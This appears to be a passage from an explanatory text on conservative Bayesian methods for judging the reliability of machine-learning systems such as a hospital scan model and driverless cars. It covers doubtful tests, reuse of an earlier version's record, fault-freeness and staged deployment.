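| 90% | 99% | 92% | 8,300 |

A strong prior reduces the number of scans needed from the 30,000 given by the rule of three to 8,300. But an assessor who is 92% confident of the stricter claim after 3,000 scans was already 90% confident before she saw any.

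One miss can remove nearly all of this confidence. Suppose the assessor began 50% confident that the model met the one-in-10,000 goal, and also thinks that no model could miss fewer than one finding in a million. If the record contains one miss in 3,000 scans, her conservative confidence in one in 1,000 is 2%, compared with 94% if there had been no misses. The least favourable prior now places that 50% at a θ of one in a million, where a miss in 3,000 scans would be very unlikely. If the 50% were placed at one in 10,000, where such a miss is fairly likely, her confidence would be 60%. She can avoid the lower figure by specifying more of her prior, for instance that she never thought the model nearly perfect. As she specifies more, the results approach those of ordinary Bayesian inference, according to *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*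 (2025).

An assessment meant to be cautious can still be too optimistic. Zhao and colleagues point out that the least favourable prior for one question, such as whether the rate is below a bound, is not the least favourable for another, such as what rate to expect, so reusing it will give optimistic answers. Incomplete records can cause the same problem. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) examined logs that record when a program failed but not whether it raised a false alarm or missed a danger, and found that even conservative use of such logs may lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions.

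### Evidence from an earlier version

Engineers call an argument that relies on a product's service history a proven-in-use argument. Schäbe and Braband (2015), in *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments*, explain that engineers need one when a product will be used in a different environment from the one it was developed for. An updated model raises a similar problem, because its history comes from the old version.

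Zhao and colleagues let the assessor state how sure she is that the new version is no worse than the old one. If she is certain, she can count the old trials as if the new version had passed them. Even a little doubt adds a lot of testing. In their example, 69 million clean miles by the old version are enough for someone who is certain. Someone who is 99% sure needs another 19 million from the new version, and someone who is 80% sure needs another 170 million. Those 170 million miles are more than the old version needed, because the assessor's strong prior opinion was about the old version.

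A longer record for the old version can even reduce confidence in the new one. Suppose the old scan model read 3,000 scans without a miss, the assessor had given it a 50% chance of meeting the one-in-10,000 goal, and she is 90% sure that the new version is no worse. With no trials of the new version, her conservative confidence that it misses at most one in 1,000 is 70%. This confidence peaks at about 71% when the old record reaches 4,000 scans and falls to 17% by 30,000. Under the least favourable prior, the new version is worse only if the old one was nearly perfect. A very long clean record makes it more probable that the old version was nearly perfect, and the assessor's 10% doubt about the new version could all fall on that case.

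*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) finds a milder limit for cars that move to a new area. In its example, 1,000 clean scenarios in the old area raise confidence from 84% to 90%, and further ones add almost nothing. The hospital can do better than either by measuring how often the two versions disagree, instead of relying on the unsupported opinion that the new version is no worse.

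### Doubting the test itself

All these calculations assume that the trials are independent. The design effect corrects for clusters that an evaluator can identify, but she may also suspect a connection between trials that she cannot identify. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) includes this suspicion in the prior. Its model has two unknowns, the overall failure rate and the probability that a failure is followed by another on the next trial. If outcomes are perfectly correlated, a program either passes every trial or fails every trial. A program with failure rate b then passes the whole test with probability 1 − b, regardless of the number of trials.

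That may sound far-fetched, but ordinary faults in a test have much the same effect. All the cases may have been easy, the procedure that generates them may never produce the kind on which the program fails, or the person or program marking the answers may overlook the failures. If δ is the prior probability that successive outcomes are positively correlated, and it is no more than 1 − θ, the least favourable prior gives

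confidence = θ(1 − ε)^n ÷ [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ − δ)(1 − b)^n + δ(1 − b)].

The last term does not shrink as n grows. For the scan model with θ at 50% and δ at 5%, 3,000 clean scans give 84% confidence, instead of 94%, that the miss rate is at most one in 1,000. Confidence peaks at about 85% after some 4,500 scans and falls to 33% after 30,000, because by then even a good model would probably have missed something, while a test that cannot detect misses would still show none.

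Salako and Zhao conclude that testing is futile for an assessor who begins with too little confidence. If θ and δ add up to 100% or more, her doubts about the test are at least as large as her doubts about the program, and a clean record cannot raise her confidence appreciably. With both at 50%, the 3,000 scans lower her confidence from 50% to 43%. She should look for other evidence before running the trials.

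Assuming independence does little harm when the assessor's doubt about it is small compared with the chance of error she will accept. At a δ of 0.1%, the scan model's figure is still about 94%. But an assessor who wants to be 99% confident can hardly accept a 1% chance that the test was unable to reveal failures. In one of Salako and Zhao's examples, with 100,000 clean trials and a goal of one failure in 100,000, the upper bound on the failure rate at 99% confidence is about one in 21,000 if the trials are certainly independent. A δ of 0.35% raises it to one in ten. Suspecting instead that failures and successes tend to alternate makes no noticeable difference when the record is clean.

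### Why a few failures can help

Salako and Zhao also found that a clean record can justify less confidence than one with a few failures. A simplified case shows how. Before the tests, an assessor gives a 50% probability to a good model that misses one scan in 10,000, 45% to a poor one that misses one in 1,000, and 5% to a test that cannot reveal misses at all. If the scans are independent whenever the test works, Bayes' rule gives:

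| Record | Good model | Poor model | Test that cannot reveal misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 scans, no misses | 84% | 5% | 11% |
| 3,000 scans, one miss | 62% | 38% | 0% |
| 30,000 scans, no misses | 33% | under 0.1% | 67% |
| 30,000 scans, three misses | over 99.9% | under 0.1% | 0% |

In the short record, a miss lowers confidence in the model. Over 30,000 scans, however, a good model should miss about three findings, so the assessor should hope to see three misses. Those misses also prove that the test can reveal a miss. If the model is good and the test works, a record with no misses would occur only 5% of the time.

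This makes sense because a failure is evidence about the test as well as the model, much as a second report from Bovens and Hartmann's instrument was evidence about the instrument. The failures do not improve the model. In Salako and Zhao's conservative version, each one still greatly increases the number of later successes required, and a few isolated failures can leave an assessor whose δ is at least as large as θ with no confidence.

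The hospital can check whether its test works without waiting for a miss. As with a judging model, it can include an earlier version's misreadings and see whether the doctors who mark the trials notice. If they catch nearly all of them, the 5% should fall a long way, which makes the clean record stronger evidence.

### Programs that may have no faults

A simple program may contain no faults of the relevant kind and so never fail. For the claim that the rate is at most one in 1,000, setting ε to zero in the first formula gives 95% confidence after 3,000 clean trials if θ is 50%. Doubt about the test then puts a ceiling on confidence instead of eventually driving it down, because a faultless program remains a plausible explanation of a clean record however long the record gets. If δ is 5%, the ceiling is 91%. Salako and Zhao apply this to a nuclear reactor's protection system that an assessor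 is 70% sure has no faults.

Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, use the same idea to explain how airliner certification might work. The guidelines set 71 objectives for the most critical software. On this account, meeting them gives certifiers a probability p that the software has no dangerous faults. If faulty software fails on a fraction f of flights,

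probability of n flights without a failure = p + (1 − p)(1 − f)^n.

The chance that software never fails is at least the chance that it has no flaws. If there is a 99% chance that it has none, it has at least a 99% chance of never failing, even over the hundreds of millions of flights that one type of aircraft may make. Three researchers proposed testing the theory by asking certifiers, for example, how many of 100 systems that met a group of objectives they would expect ever to fail because of the flaws those objectives target. Without good figures of that kind, the theory explains why current practice could be reasonable but doesn't show that it is.

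### Extending use in steps

Certifiers also want some protection if the software does have faults, but flight tests provide only about 1,000 flights. Rushby and colleagues argue that certifiers initially need enough confidence only for perhaps the first six months, when few aircraft are flying, rather than for the aircraft type's whole lifetime. If those months pass without a failure, the longer record can support the next six months with a larger fleet.

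The case for starting small is strong because early risk depends mostly on the chance that the safety claim is wrong. In *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024) consider a system whose assessors are 99% sure that it fails at most once in a billion uses and certain that it fails at most once in 1,000. The chance of failure on the next use is then at most about one in 100,000, and almost all of that comes from the 1% doubt. Failure-free use lowers this bound slowly. If the assessors are instead 80% confident in a rate of one in 100,000, lowering the bound to one in 10,000 takes about 1,000 failure-free uses.

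The 2022 paper by the same three calculates how far each step can go. Let p again be the prior probability that the system has no faults. The least favourable alternative is a moderately unreliable system, because a very bad one would probably have failed already and a very good one would do little harm. The amount of further use that a clean record supports is then a multiple of the record:

| Prior probability of no faults | Further use with 95% confidence of no failure, as a multiple of past clean use |
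|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2 |
| 72% | 0.5 |
| 82% | 1 |
| 90% | 3 |
| 92% | 5 |

Someone who starts at 50% with 3,000 clean uses can allow 600 more uses, then 720, and reach 30,000 in 13 steps. Each step carries at most a 5% risk of failure, but the risk over all 13 can be as high as 40%. Although small steps don't remove that risk, they let the operators stop after the first failure, before the system is in use everywhere.

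The argument works only under certain conditions:

- Someone must have sound reasons for the prior, since the first step rests on it almost entirely.
- The system and the way people use it must stay the same, and failures must be independent. An update or a new kind of hospital interrupts the record.
- The operators must notice failures when they happen, and stop and reassess when they do.
- Growth must be slow enough. Bishop and colleagues show that if five times the past amount of use is acceptable, a fleet of constant size can run for five more years after one clean year. A fleet that has grown steadily from nothing, and keeps growing, uses up the same allowance in about a year and a half (√6 − 1 ≈ 1.45 years).

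A car that relies on machine learning will almost certainly have faults, so Bishop and colleagues use the table only for the car's early tests. They suppose that a developer is 80% confident that the accident rate is at most one in 100 million kilometres, and accepts a 10% risk of an accident during the test. Each accident-free vehicle-month then supports three more. The developer can run one car in the first month, three in the second and nine in the third. Those 13 vehicle-months, if accident-free, support 39 more, or 4.3 months with nine cars. The approximation holds for about 100 vehicle-months. Beyond that, even a car that meets the claimed rate adds noticeably to the risk.

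The scan model reaches that point much sooner, since its hospital accepts one miss in 10,000 scans and must expect some misses. The hospital would do better to limit the expected number of misses at each stage. With a 50% prior that the model meets the one-in-10,000 goal and 3,000 scans without a miss, the least favourable prior gives an expected miss rate of about one in 5,200. If the model then read 1,000 scans alone, the expected number of misses would be at most about 0.2. Doctors would still have to check those scans later so that the hospital could learn of any misses and add the scans to the record.

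### What a prior for a learned model can rest on

The main objection to this approach is that there is little evidence on which to base a prior for a machine-learning model. Engineers gain confidence in a conventional program by comparing its code with a detailed specification. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, notes that developers of learned models use training data instead of such a specification, and that standard software checks are not well suited to finding errors caused by gaps in those data. There is no accepted argument that a learned model is free of faults, and Salako and Zhao say that nobody should expect the software of a driverless car to be. If θ is only a guess, the percentage the formula gives will look better supported than it is.

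However, the method needs only a defensible probability that the failure rate is below some goal, not freedom from faults, so weaker evidence can help. Burton recommends combining direct tests with targeted tests of known weaknesses, formal proofs of particular properties, and checks that catch the model's errors during use. None of these gives a value of θ by itself, so an assessor still has to judge how much weight to give them.

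Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the prior on a simpler safety system that watches over the learned one, such as a monitor that brings a car to a safe stop. Engineers may be able to verify the monitor by conventional methods. Bishop and colleagues reply that dangerous situations can be hard to detect and that a monitor's effectiveness depends on the car it is watching. A hospital could similarly use a monitor to send every unusual-looking scan to a doctor, but this helps only if the model's misses tend to be on unusual-looking scans, which has to be measured with the model and monitor working together.

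Past experience with similar claims is probably the best source for a starting level of confidence. Zhao and colleagues propose asking what fraction of similar systems that passed similar checks turned out to be as safe as their assessors believed, and Bishop and colleagues call for studies of how often safety claims have been wrong and by how much. If four of ten comparable scan models had met the one-in-10,000 goal in practice, 40% would be a reasonable starting confidence that a new model meets it, and 3,000 clean scans would then raise confidence that its failure rate is no worse than one in 1,000 to 91%. Ten models is a small sample, and the count should include failures such as the first Epic sepsis model's score at Michigan.

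An assessor with no such figures can work backwards to find how confident she must have been before the tests for the record to bring her to 95%. For a miss rate of at most one in 1,000, using the one-in-10,000 goal, she must have been 56% confident. For the hospital's limit of one in 10,000, using the one-in-100,000 goal, she must have been 94% confident.
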